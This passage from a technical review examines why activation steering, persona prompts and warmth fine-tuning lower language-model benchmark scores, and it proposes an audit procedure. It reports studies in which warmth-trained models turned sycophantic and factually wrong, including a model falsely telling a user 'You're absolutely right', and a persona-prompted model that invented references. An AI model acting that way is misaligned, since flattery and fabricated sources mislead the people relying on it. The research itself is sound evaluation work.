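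The coherence level at which two methods are compared can change which one looks better. On Qwen2.5-7B, a vector built from average differences had a trait score of 74.8 at a coherence of 80, while a trained vector scored 69.5. At the coherence level of prompting, the average-difference vector scored 34.8 and the trained vector 51.8. When two interventions differ on a capability benchmark, matching their coherence rules out the explanation that one produces more garbled text. But incoherence can be part of the damage, so researchers also need to report how strong each intervention had to be and how much it lowered the benchmark score before matching.

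### An audit in order

A team can do these checks in the following order, which puts those that use saved outputs before those that require new runs.

1. **Write the plan.** Choose the benchmarks, token limit, extraction rules and non-inferiority margin. Estimate the flip rate from a small trial and calculate how many questions the margin requires. Set aside a separate group of questions for the final test.
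2. **Run the models on the same questions.** Run the base model twice and the altered model at several strengths. Save every response in full with its stop reason. The flips between the two base runs show how much noise to expect.
3. **Calculate the bounds.** Count unparsed, truncated and refused answers separately for each condition. If the whole range of possible changes is narrow compared with the margin, there is little to gain from labelling the unparsed answers.
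4. **Correct the scores.** Apply a second extraction rule, then label the unparsed answers and a random sample of the parsed ones by hand. The labeller shouldn't know which model wrote each response, though a strong style may give it away.
5. **Compare the corrected results question by question.** Report the flips in both directions, McNemar's test, and the 95% interval next to the margin. With several benchmarks, require each one to pass, so that a gain on one can't hide a loss on another.
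6. **Try to recover the wrong answers.** With the intervention still active, raise the token limit, ask for full working and vary the layout. Do the same for the base model, and rerun all the questions, not just the failures.
7. **Run the controls.** Repeat the benchmark with random vectors matched for off-target change, shuffled-label vectors and the reversed vector, using several of each random kind. For a persona or style-trained model, use the equivalent prompt or training control.
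8. **Check that the audit can detect a loss.** Apply it to a setting that is known to do damage, such as a very high steering strength. If the audit finds nothing there, a clean result at the chosen strength means little.
9. **Freeze the setting and test it on the reserved questions.** Include at least one task that played no part in choosing the strength and one that requires long written answers. If the setting fails, report the failure. A team that picks a new strength at this point needs another set of unused questions to test it.

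## What activation steering studies show

Steering can lower a benchmark score by 15 points or more, but studies that find such drops rarely report how many of the steered model's answers the scorer could not parse. Readers have to infer the cause of the drop from other details, such as whether the score is below chance or whether a different prompt raises it again.

### A safe range in Claude 3 Sonnet

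Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early test, found that weak steering did little harm. The company steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features, directions in the residual stream that respond to topics such as gender bias or political neutrality. It added each feature at nine strengths from −20 to 20 and measured accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. Accuracy was highest between −5 and 5 for all 29 features. It fell sharply outside that range, in some cases until the model was unusable.

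Accuracy stayed stable within the range even though the steering was strong enough to change the model's behavior. Moving the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 raised a measure of gender bias by 10% and, unexpectedly, a measure of age bias by 13%.

Anthropic estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question instead of letter probabilities, so the scores should reflect any trouble the model had answering. But Anthropic's post doesn't explain how samples without a valid choice were scored, so the drop in accuracy at high steering strengths could have any of the three causes. Sampling noise could also hide small losses within the range, and multiple-choice tests reveal little about long answers. The same range worked for every feature, which suggests that accuracy depends more on steering strength than on what the feature represents. Steering with random directions of the same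 length would test this.

Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3 Sonnet. The other steering studies in this section used open-weight models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

### Fourteen styles on 171 questions

Sprejer and colleagues steered two Llama models toward 14 styles, including humorous, concise, educational and empathetic. They asked the models 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, in four conditions: unsteered, with a prompt requesting the style, with Auto Steer, and with both. GPT-4o-mini rated the coherence and style of each response from 1 to 5. The table gives averages over all styles.

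| | Unsteered | Style prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 8B model | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Coherence, 8B model | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| Style, 8B model | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Accuracy, 70B model | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |
| Coherence, 70B model | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |

The paper's headline result for the smaller model is a drop from 66% with prompting to 46% with steering, a useful comparison for someone choosing between the two methods. The unsteered score is a better baseline for measuring what steering did to the model. Against that baseline, the drop is 17.8 points instead of 19.9 for the smaller model, and 12.1 instead of 13.5 for the larger one.

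Sprejer and colleagues conclude that steering disrupts reasoning as well as wording. In the smaller model, coherence was 4.62 with prompting but 2.24 with steering. Coherence and accuracy correlated at about 0.3 in both models. Responses rated near 1 for coherence were right 30% to 35% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for those rated 5. Text with severe contradictions is unlikely to contain sound reasoning, so some of the damage is probably a real loss of capability.

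The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scoring rule alone would produce some correlation. Incoherent responses often lacked the required answer tag, so they would have scored lower even if they had all chosen the right option. Hard questions may also lead to both confused text and wrong answers without any steering. Nobody compared GPT-4o-mini's ratings with human ones, so it may have rated jokes as incoherent, much as the judge in *Persona Matters* may have penalized humor.

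The paper doesn't report the share of responses without a tag, which would help narrow down the cause. If the unsteered models always gave a tag and steering didn't change accuracy among tagged answers, missing tags in 28% of the smaller model's steered responses would explain its whole drop, and 14% would be enough for the larger model. If hardly any tags were missing, wrong choices would explain nearly all of the drop in both models. Sprejer and colleagues published their code and results, so other researchers could count the missing tags and check those responses for correct answers.

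The condition that combined steering with a prompt is the best evidence for the type of loss. Steering toward the educational style lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 24.7%, about the same as guessing. When the prompt also asked for that style, accuracy was 50.9% with the steering still on, a net gain of about 45 questions. The part of the loss that the prompt reversed was therefore a scoring artifact or a recoverable loss, not a capability loss. The remaining gap to the unsteered model, which scored 66.1% in that comparison, could be any of the three.

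Sprejer and colleagues also argue that the steering mechanism lowers accuracy, rather than the styles themselves, since prompting for the same styles did not lower it. But those prompts barely changed the style, raising the style score in the larger model only from 3.09 to 3.11. The combined condition supports the argument better, because it produced the strongest style in the smaller model and still had higher accuracy than steering alone.

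The losses varied widely by style. In the smaller model, steering toward concise, diplomatic or persuasive answers left accuracy near 61%, while humorous and emotional steering lowered it to 32% and 33%. Sprejer and colleagues tested only the vendor's default strength, so a weaker setting might have reduced accuracy much less.

### Personality traits and their opposites

In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered models toward high and low levels of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They found individual neurons whose activity differed between high-trait and low-trait text. To induce a trait, they boosted the neurons associated with it and suppressed those associated with its opposite.

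One study tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and a Qwen2.5 series from 0.5 to 14 billion. In the four models, each of the ten personas tested raised the average score on IFEval, which checks whether responses obey instructions such as a length limit, by 10.9 to 15.1 points. Each also lowered the average score on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. The low-extraversion persona caused the largest drop, 39.5 points.

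It is odd that opposite traits move a score in the same direction. If the high setting of a trait changes the score by d_H and the low setting by d_L, the change can be split into two parts:

$$\text{shared part}=\frac{d_H+d_L}{2},\qquad \text{trait part}=\frac{d_H-d_L}{2}.$$

All ten IFEval gains lie between 10.9 and 15.1 points. For every trait, the part of the gain shared by the high and low settings is therefore at least 10.9 points, and the part due to the trait itself is at most 2.1 points in either direction. Nearly all of the gain must come from something the two settings have in common.

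The steering method itself is a likely cause, because both settings boost some neurons and suppress others and so may disturb the model in similar ways. A control that boosts and suppresses the same number of randomly chosen neurons would measure this effect, but Chen and colleagues compare the personas only with the unsteered model.

A change in answer format could also contribute to the shared part. IFEval mostly tests the form of a response, so a gain of more than 10 points is a sign that the form changed. The gain is surprising because role prompts made all eight models that Ji and colleagues tested worse at meeting similar requirements.

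Chen and colleagues used a relaxed extraction rule for GSM8K so that they wouldn't miss correct answers in an unusual format, but they used official scoring scripts for the other benchmarks. A steered model that stopped using the expected answer phrase could therefore lose points on BBH without getting more problems wrong. Steering often lowered mathematics scores too, and a strict extraction rule can't explain that drop. The paper doesn't report how many answers were unparsed on any benchmark.

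Some of the unsteered scores were close to guessing. GPQA questions have four options, and the eight models scored between 22.8% and 31.5%. On 448 questions, guessing would score between 21% and 29% about 95% of the time. Three models fall within that range, and the other five are less than 3 points above it. The smallest Qwen model scored 30.1%, the same as Llama 3 8B.

A model that is guessing on GPQA has almost no measurable science ability to lose, so changes in its score need another explanation, such as a preference for certain answer letters or a change in the number of parsed answers. Gains may have similar causes. The best persona raised Llama 3 8B from 30.1% to 42.0% on GPQA, and a personality trait is unlikely to have added that much graduate-level science knowledge.

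A score below chance suggests a problem with the format of the answers. The smallest Qwen model scored 11.7% on BBH without steering. Most BBH tasks offer a few fixed options, so random guessing should score higher. Many of the model's answers were probably missing or in the wrong format before any steering.

Chen and colleagues interpret their results as changes in cognition, drawing on theories of human personality such as the idea that anxiety impairs thinking by using up working memory. Several findings support an effect beyond general disruption. BBH scores fell in all four models, which come from different developers. The high and low settings also differed by an average of 12.0 points for openness and 11.7 for extraversion, and the high setting did better in about 90% of the combinations of model and benchmark. An error that affected both settings equally could not produce those gaps.

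The match with human psychology is less convincing. The direction of the effect agreed with human findings in 14 of 19 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least 14 matches about 3% of the time, but they share models and questions. The paper also counts eight benchmarks for openness, although it tested only six.

Format drift might also explain the differences between traits. A model steered toward low extraversion may write less and so skip the working that BBH problems need, in which case some of the 39.5-point loss would be recoverable. Shorter answers don't necessarily cause such a large loss, though, since VERS cut the length of GSM8K responses by almost half while losing less than 1 point. Researchers could test this explanation by reporting response lengths for each persona and asking the steered models to show their full working.

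The effect may also be smaller in larger models. Within the Qwen series, the changes on BBH and GSM8K were greatest at 7 billion parameters and close to noise at 14 billion.

### A refusal feature that lowers arithmetic scores

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence that steering can make answers wrong in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that was active during refusals in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and held that feature at a fixed high value to make the model refuse more harmful requests.

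| Feature value | Unsafe requests refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58.3% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 90.7% | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 96.0% | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |

O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals in the model's answers to the benchmark questions and found none, so refusals don't explain the lower scores. The autoencoder doesn't explain them either, because the model scored 66.5% on MMLU and 85.7% on GSM8K when they passed the activations through it without changing the feature. Steering with a feature for philosophy also lowered the scores, in some cases by more, so the damage isn't specific to the refusal feature.

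A preference for one letter may account for part of the MMLU loss. The correct answers were spread almost evenly over the four letters, but the steered model chose C far more often than any other. Gao and colleagues found a similar preference with some of their vectors. Permuting the options would show how many of the lost questions the model would get right again.

Answer letters can't explain the GSM8K result, because the prompt for that test asked only that the last number in the response be the answer, with no special tag. A fall of 47 points under such a lenient rule is good evidence that many answers really were wrong. In one example, a building has 15 floors with 8 units each, and three quarters of the units are occupied. The steered model answered that 270 units were empty, although the building has only 120.

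It is still unclear whether the GSM8K loss was recoverable. The published examples include only the final numbers, so readers can't tell whether the steered model wrote out its working. If it had stopped, a firmer request to show each step might restore many of the correct answers.

More extreme settings produced scores that can't reflect knowledge. Multiplying the feature's natural value by 1,000 lowered MMLU accuracy to 0.26%. Choosing valid letters at random would give 25%, so only about 1% of the replies can have contained a valid letter, unless the model chose wrong letters more often than chance. TruthfulQA accuracy at the same setting was 62.6%, close to the unsteered score.

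Llama 3.1 8B behaved similarly. With one feature at a value of 4, it scored 0.18% on TruthfulQA, where it only had to answer "True" or "False". With another feature at the same value, it scored 0.38% on GSM8K but 53.5% on TruthfulQA. These uneven collapses suggest that steering broke the answer format on some tests but not others. The main setting of 12 is less extreme, but invalid replies may also have contributed to its MMLU loss.

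O'Brien and colleagues avoided most of the damage by steering with the feature only on prompts that a classifier had flagged as unsafe. Phi-3 Mini then scored 66.2% on MMLU and 84.7% on GSM8K, and still refused 85.9% of unsafe requests.

### Newly learned facts that disappear under steering

*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, describes a model that certainly had the knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts about events after December 2023, with 20 practice conversations per fact. Its accuracy on newly worded questions about them rose from about 6% to 93%.

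Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also make it hallucinate more, so the researchers steered it away from hallucination. Steering strongly enough to return hallucination to its original level reduced accuracy on the new facts to 37%. Preventative steering instead applies the vector during fine-tuning and removes it before the model is used. This controlled hallucination equally well, with accuracy at 79%.

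Under ordinary steering, the model failed to state most of what it had learned. The 56-point loss can't be a failure to learn, because the same weights scored 93% without the vector. An extraction rule can't have caused it either, because GPT-4.1-mini read the responses and compared them with the facts.

Some of those failures may have been abstentions, since a vector that discourages invented statements could also make the model say it doesn't know, especially about recent events. The post doesn't separate abstentions from false answers. A follow-up that required the model to answer, with the vector still active, would show how many of the facts it could still produce. MMLU accuracy also fell substantially, which suggests broader damage, not just caution about recent events.

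With preventative steering, the vector is off during the test, so the 14-point shortfall must instead mean that the model learned fewer of the facts or became more reluctant to state them.

### Pushing tokens that need no correction

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, traced a 16-point loss to steering that acted on the wrong tokens. They wanted to restore honesty in models whose system prompt told them to deceive. Their steering direction separates honest from dishonest responses, and a classifier sets a boundary m along it. If ρ is the position of a token's activation along this direction, their three methods work as follows:

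- **Fixed steering** adds the same vector to every token.
- **Target steering** moves every token with ρ < m to one fixed point on the honest side.
- **Mirror steering** moves the same tokens by 2α(m − ρ), so a token just below the boundary hardly moves.

The table gives MMLU accuracy for Llama-3.3-70B at the strength chosen for each method.

| Method | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | 82.2% |
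| Mirror | 78.9% |
| Fixed | about 69% |
| Target | 65.8% |

Herbster and colleagues explain that this model's activations for ordinary questions lie near or below the honesty boundary. Target steering therefore changed many tokens that had nothing to do with dishonesty. It also moved them far, because the target lay 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest response.

The comparison with mirror steering supports this explanation. Both methods act on tokens below the same boundary, in the same layer and direction, but mirror steering barely moves tokens close to the boundary, and it lowered the score by only about 3 points. In Qwen3.6-27B, target steering toward honesty changed MMLU accuracy by no more than about 0.6 points. Steering toward honesty therefore doesn't always cause a large loss, even with target steering.

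The explanation identifies what triggered the loss but not whether it was capability loss or format drift. The paper doesn't describe how it extracted MMLU answers or scored missing ones. Target steering also lowered the model's results on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, where a language model judges open-ended responses, so a failure to find option letters can't be the whole problem.

Unparsed answers probably mattered more at higher strengths. Strong fixed steering toward compassion pushed MMLU accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. On a separate set of emotional prompts, it lengthened responses from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, close to the limit of 1,024. If it had the same effect on MMLU, some responses may have reached the limit before giving an answer.

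High coherence did not prevent the loss. Herbster and colleagues chose strengths that kept coherence at 90% or more of its normal level, and target steering scored 87 out of 100 on the honesty scenarios. They did not rate the MMLU responses for coherence, but the result suggests that coherence is not a safe substitute for a benchmark. Accuracy may fall without the incoherent text that Sprejer and colleagues took as a sign of damaged reasoning.

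### An unexplained collapse in Phi-4-reasoning

In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tried to improve reasoning by steering different paragraphs of a response in different ways. They built vectors for eight roles, such as a planner, a verifier and an "arbiter" that commits to an answer. They used a statistical model to find which roles, at which points in a response, best predicted a correct answer. They then strengthened or weakened those roles in the corresponding paragraphs and tested four models on 504 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

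| Model | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 63.3% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 62.3% | 64.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 44.4% | 48.8% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53.0% | 38.5% |

The three gains are 4, 11 and 22 questions, and the paper gives no significance tests. Phi-4-reasoning's loss of 73 questions is too large to be due to chance. Herrmann and colleagues don't claim to know its cause and recommend inspecting the steered responses.

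Truncation is a likely cause of the loss. The experiment allowed up to 3,072 tokens, but the same model averaged about twice that on Srivastava and colleagues' basic tasks. Many of its responses may have reached the limit even without steering, and a vector that made the model plan or check more would have lengthened others until they were cut off too. If so, a higher limit would recover much of the loss.

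The steering could also have ended the reasoning too soon. In one example, strengthening the arbiter in the fourth paragraph made the DeepSeek model commit to a solution and stop. The stop reasons would distinguish this from truncation.

A third possibility is that the steering was too strong. Phi-4-reasoning received a coefficient of 2.5, the highest value in the search. Herrmann and colleagues had chosen it using four personas, only one of which was among the final eight. They suggest choosing the layer and strength again with the final set. Until someone does that and reads the responses, the drop could be a scoring artifact, a recoverable loss or a capability loss.

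### What each study rules out

The studies differ most in how they treated unparsed answers and which explanations they tested. It is also hard to tell whether the GSM8K losses Raj reports under steering come from capability loss or format drift.

| Study | Main result | Unparsed answers | Ruled out | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | MMLU accuracy largely kept at strengths from −5 to 5 | Treatment not described | A large MMLU loss from weak steering with these features | Small losses, losses in long answers, and any cause at higher strengths |
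| Sprejer and colleagues | MMLU down 17.8 points (8B) and 12.1 (70B) | Counted as wrong, with no rate given | Capability loss as the cause of the whole drop for the educational style | A mixture of all three causes |
| Chen and colleagues | BBH down by up to 39.5 points | No rate given; relaxed extraction only on GSM8K | Opposite traits as the main source of the IFEval gains | All three causes |
| O'Brien and colleagues | GSM8K down 46.9 points, MMLU down 32.8 | Marked as invalid on MMLU | Refusals, the autoencoder itself, and a missing answer tag on GSM8K | Recoverable or capability loss on GSM8K; also a letter preference on MMLU |
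| *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* | Recall of new facts down from 93% to 37% | No extraction rule; a model judged the responses | Facts missing from the weights, and parser errors | Abstention, other recoverable loss, or capability loss |
| Herbster and colleagues | MMLU down 16.4 points with target steering | Treatment not described | An unavoidable cost of steering toward honesty | All three causes |
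| Herrmann and colleagues | Phi-4-reasoning down 14.5 points on MMLU-Pro | Treatment not described | Chance | All three causes, with truncation a strong suspect |

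## What persona prompts and style training show

Unlike most of the steering studies, Guerra-Solano and Li report how many answers the scorer could not parse. Their figures for persona prompts suggest that unparsed answers matter a lot in the smallest models and hardly at all in the larger ones. Studies of open-ended tasks show that breaking a format rule can be the failure a test is meant to measure, and studies of warmth training show that a model can keep its benchmark scores while giving users worse answers.

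### Forty-one personas in 48 settings

Guerra-Solano and Li gave five open-weight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters about 5,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from mathematics to social customs. The 41 personas included a biologist, a lawyer, a young person and a Democrat, as well as a control with no persona. They tested each persona in 48 settings, combining four ways of assigning the persona, four wordings of the question prompt and three temperatures, which control how random the model's choice of words is.

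Three measures describe how much the results depend on the setting:

- **Accuracy instability** is the average gap in accuracy between two settings for the same persona.
- **Outcome instability** reflects how far a persona moves up or down the ranking of personas from one setting to another. Settings in which the personas differ more count for more.
- **Question instability** is the share of the questions a persona ever got right that it did not get right every time.

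If C(p, s) is the set of questions that persona p answers correctly in setting s, and there are |P| personas, question instability is

$$I_Q=1-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p}\frac{\left|\bigcap_{s} C(p,s)\right|}{\left|\bigcup_{s} C(p,s)\right|}.$$

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy instability | Outcome instability | Question instability | Unparsed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.1% | 3.7 points | 18.8 | 99.96% | 9.0% |
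| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43.7% | 6.6 points | 14.3 | 98.6% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 3.0 points | 5.8 | 78.3% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.8% | 1.0 points | 4.5 | 57.7% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.7% | 1.6 points | 4.8 | 52.8% | 0.1% |

The question instability figures look alarming because the measure is very strict. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time has only about a 9% chance of answering it correctly in all 48 settings. When Guerra-Solano and Li used 12 settings, the figure for Qwen2.5 14B fell from 52.8% to 32.1%. High question instability therefore doesn't mean that a persona has made the model forget anything.

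### Unparsed answers in small and large models

Guerra-Solano and Li conclude that parsing errors are too few to explain the differences between settings. Their figures support this for the larger models but not for the smallest. The table compares two models under the four question prompts. The last column for each model is calculated from the other two.

| Question prompt | 1.5B: unparsed | 1.5B: wrong in total | 1.5B: accuracy among parsed | 14B: unparsed | 14B: wrong in total | 14B: accuracy among parsed |
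|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option number only | 23.6% | 57.6% | 55.5% | 0.1% | 27.4% | 72.7% |
| Option number only, consider your persona | 9.9% | 50.4% | 55.0% | 0.1% | 27.7% | 72.4% |
| Explain, then option number | 27.2% | 61.7% | 52.6% | 0.2% | 25.5% | 74.6% |
| Explain, consider your persona | 14.8% | 55.4% | 52.3% | 0.2% | 24.7% | 75.5% |

In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, total errors vary by 11.3 points across the prompts, while accuracy among parsed answers varies by only 3.2. Most of the variation therefore follows the parse rate. The wording of the persona prompt has a similar effect. When the prompt told this model to mirror the persona's knowledge and abilities, instead of just naming the persona, unparsed answers rose by 12.3 points and total errors by 6.0. The rise in unparsed answers is about twice the rise in total errors, although Guerra-Solano and Li mention this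 as a case that parsing errors can't account for.

These figures don't prove that the small model's ability stayed the same, because the parsed answers come from different questions under each prompt. Reading the unparsed answers would show how many contained the right option. Parsing failures also can't explain every difference in this model's results. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased unparsed answers by 1.8 points but errors by 4.2 points.

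Almost every answer from the 14-billion-parameter model was parsed, so the 3-point range in errors must come from which answers the model chose. Guerra-Solano and Li attribute the better results with "explain" prompts to the written reasoning, which helps larger models more. If they are right, some of the errors under the short prompts are recoverable, because the model gets more questions right when it can write out its reasoning.

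### Why the best persona changes

Guerra-Solano and Li compared a setting that was stable by their measures with one that was unstable. In the stable setting, the prompt gave only the persona's name and asked for only the option number, and the temperature was 0. In the unstable setting, the prompt told the model to adopt the persona's identity and asked for an explanation that took the persona into account, and the temperature was 1. In all five models, the best and worst personas differed between the two settings.

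This comparison changes three things at once, so it can't show that the question prompt alone reversed the ranking. But when Guerra-Solano and Li varied one factor at a time, the question prompt generally caused more instability than the temperature or the persona wording. A persona may rank first under one prompt for reasons other than ability. For example, it may have led the model to put the option number where the parser searches for it, or to write out more steps when the prompt allowed it.

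Chance can also affect the ranking. If all 41 personas were equally good and any two runs differed on 20% of the 5,000 questions, the best and worst personas would still be about 2 points apart. If an expert persona improved ability, its advantage should persist under different prompts, but the occupational personas were no more stable on questions in their own fields than other personas were. Before concluding that a persona improves ability, researchers should compare it with no persona under each question prompt separately and check that the difference always has the same sign.

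*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measured the probability of the correct answer token under 16 identities, which requires no parser. On average, this probability was 0.27 percentage points lower under a student persona with a negative description than under personas with positive descriptions. The difference was statistically significant but far too small to explain a large drop in a benchmark score. However, measuring token probability can miss problems in longer answers.

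### When breaking a format rule is the failure

Ji and colleagues tested eight models on requests with and without a role. Adding the role lowered the share of responses that met every demand from 89.0% to 58.9% for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest drop, and from 74.9% to 58.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the smallest. The required format was part of what the user asked for in these requests, whereas in multiple-choice tests it mainly helps the scoring program.

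One user asked for a regular expression, a pattern for searching text, that would find mentions of a 13th-month salary in German, and prohibited commas in the response. Without a persona, the model wrote only the expression and passed. As an "analyst", it added an introduction, an explanation and a note on usage, which together contained four commas. In the note, the model pointed out that the expression had no commas, as instructed, so it had applied the rule to the code but not to the rest of its response.

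A more lenient scoring rule would be a mistake when the user needs the format. A well-written response still fails a user who needs text without commas, or whose software has to read the response as JSON, if it breaks the format. In the pen question, however, a teacher who reads "Thirteen packs will do nicely" knows how many to buy, and the missing "Answer:" line matters only to the scoring program. Researchers should therefore ask whether a format rule matters to the user or only to the scoring program. If it matters to the user, they should score compliance separately from the accuracy of the content.

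Compliance can then fail in the same three ways as arithmetic. A program that counts sentences might mistake the period in "Dr. Lee" for the end of a sentence and reject a correct response, which would be a scoring artifact. The analyst might comply if the request said the ban on commas covered the whole response, including explanations, which would make the loss recoverable. If it kept adding commas however clearly the user stated the rule, the persona would have caused a capability loss in following instructions.

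Training also improves compliance, as it does other skills. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, studied how to stop models from generalizing bad behavior learned in training. In one experiment, they rewarded models both for giving harmful advice and for obeying rules such as avoiding exclamation marks or ending every sentence with "conference". Compliance rose steadily and largely carried over to a system prompt not used in training.

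### What else a role changes

Length doesn't explain the drop, although the persona responses were usually longer and more text gives a model more chances to break a rule. In a regression on about 33,000 demands, Ji and colleagues found that a persona multiplied the odds of meeting a demand by 0.124, or by 0.127 after adjusting for length. The raw scores imply a milder effect, with ratios of about 0.18 to 0.46 for meeting every demand in a response. The exact size of the effect is therefore doubtful, but adjusting for length hardly changed the estimate.

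Length mattered more for unsupported details, such as invented statistics or citations. These were slightly more common with a persona in the Qwen models, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for length. The details are still a problem, because the persona caused the extra length.

Personas also led to more expert depth and more complete procedures in seven of the eight models, according to a language-model judge, and in the Qwen models these gains remained after adjusting for length. When Ji and colleagues had four judges score the same 200 pairs of responses for correctness, two rated the persona responses slightly higher and two slightly lower. The study therefore gives strong evidence that personas make models break explicit rules, but it doesn't establish whether they make the content less accurate.

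A persona can turn a refusal into an answer. Without one, a model refused to write a medical case study that referred to nonexistent images. With the persona "Medical Researcher", it wrote a detailed study and invented references. Its score for expert depth rose from the minimum to the maximum, although the model's knowledge had not changed.

### Warmth training and factual errors

Experiments on warmth training show a loss that standard benchmarks mostly miss. They first appeared in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) published the journal version in *Nature* as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, adding a third model to one of the main controls.

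They took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer tone, with instructions to preserve the meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned Llama 8B and 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten responses. The original and warm models answered questions from four factual tests in free text, and GPT-4o graded the answers.

| Test | Subject | Increase in errors after warmth training |
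|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical questions | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and other false claims | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 points |

Error rates rose by a simple average of 6.8 percentage points, or by 7.43 points in a regression that adjusts for differences between models and tests. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so the increase is large for the easier tests.

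The first version includes an example from a warm Mistral-Small. Asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the model apologized for an earlier mix-up, told the user "You're absolutely right" and named John Swinney. There had been no mix-up, and the user had not suggested an answer. Alex Salmond had resigned and Swinney succeeded him, so no extraction rule could recover a correct answer from this response.

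Scores on MMLU and GSM8K stayed nearly flat, except that the warm Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who ran only these two benchmarks would have found little wrong with the other four warm models.

### Checks on the warmth result

Warm responses were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877 for the originals. Longer responses had slightly fewer errors, by 0.32 points per 100 characters, so the 143-character difference would account for only about half a point. When Ibrahim and colleagues controlled for length in the regression, they still found a 6.99-point increase in errors. This adjustment can't show what a warm model would have answered if told to write more, but it makes brevity an unlikely main cause. The 300-token limit is also an unlikely cause, because shorter answers are less likely to reach it.

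Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether any fine-tuning would do the same damage by training Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations in a direct, concise and unemotional "cold" style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. They were lower than the warm models' throughout, with a statistically significant difference in 79% of the conditions.

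The cold control answers much of the objection in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the training data, rather than the tone, could cause the decline. The warm and cold training sets covered the same subjects, and according to the first version, the cold responses were made from the warm ones, so facts lost in the warm rewriting would be missing from both. But training a model to be direct may itself make it more accurate. A control model trained on the unrewritten responses, which *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* calls for, would show how much of the gap comes from warmth and how much from coldness.

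Ibrahim and colleagues also used a system prompt to ask models to be warm, without any training. Errors often rose too, but the increases were smaller and less consistent across models and tests than with training. The largest were 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B, on questions where the user stated a wrong belief. These errors can't come from erased knowledge, because a system prompt leaves the weights unchanged.

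The grader could have marked warm answers down for their tone. To check its scores, Ibrahim and colleagues collected human labels for 470 responses, including 235 from the four factual tests. That sample is large enough to reveal a badly unreliable grader but small for detecting a bias of a few points. If half the 235 came from warm models and the grader misjudged 5% of answers in each half, chance alone could make the two error rates differ by more than 5 points. A larger set of human labels would be most useful for TriviaQA, which had the smallest increase.

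A smaller uncertainty comes from refusals, which Ibrahim and colleagues excluded from every test except Disinfo, where a refusal counted as correct. If a warm model attempted difficult questions the original had declined, its error rate would rise even if its knowledge and other answers stayed the same. Comparing only the questions both models attempted would remove this effect.

### Wrong answers without lost knowledge

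The warmth results show that a model can keep its benchmark ability and still answer worse. GPT-4o graded the full responses, so scoring did not depend on finding an answer tag. The MMLU and GSM8K scores make a general loss of knowledge or reasoning unlikely in four of the five models. Most likely, warmth training changed the answers the models gave even when they could have answered correctly.

The best evidence comes from questions to which the user added a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after asking for the capital of France. Both kinds of model made more errors on these questions, and the gap between them grew to 11 points. Ibrahim and colleagues also asked the same questions without the belief, so the additional errors must come from questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally. This part of the loss is recoverable, because the warm model still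 answers correctly when the user leaves out their opinion.

Emotion had a similar effect. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models was 11.9 points, compared with 7.43 without added context, even though the facts needed to answer were the same. When the user expressed admiration for the model, the gap shrank to 5.24 points.

The errors on neutral questions are harder to classify. MMLU and GSM8K contain different questions from the four factual tests, so a stable score on them can't show that a warm model still knew the facts it got wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues turned MedQA's multiple-choice exam items into conversational questions, such as a user asking about a brother's symptoms. A simple test would be to give the warm models the original exam items too. If a model picks the right diagnosis in the exam but gives a wrong one to a worried relative, it has kept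 the knowledge and the loss is recoverable.

### The drop in Llama 8B

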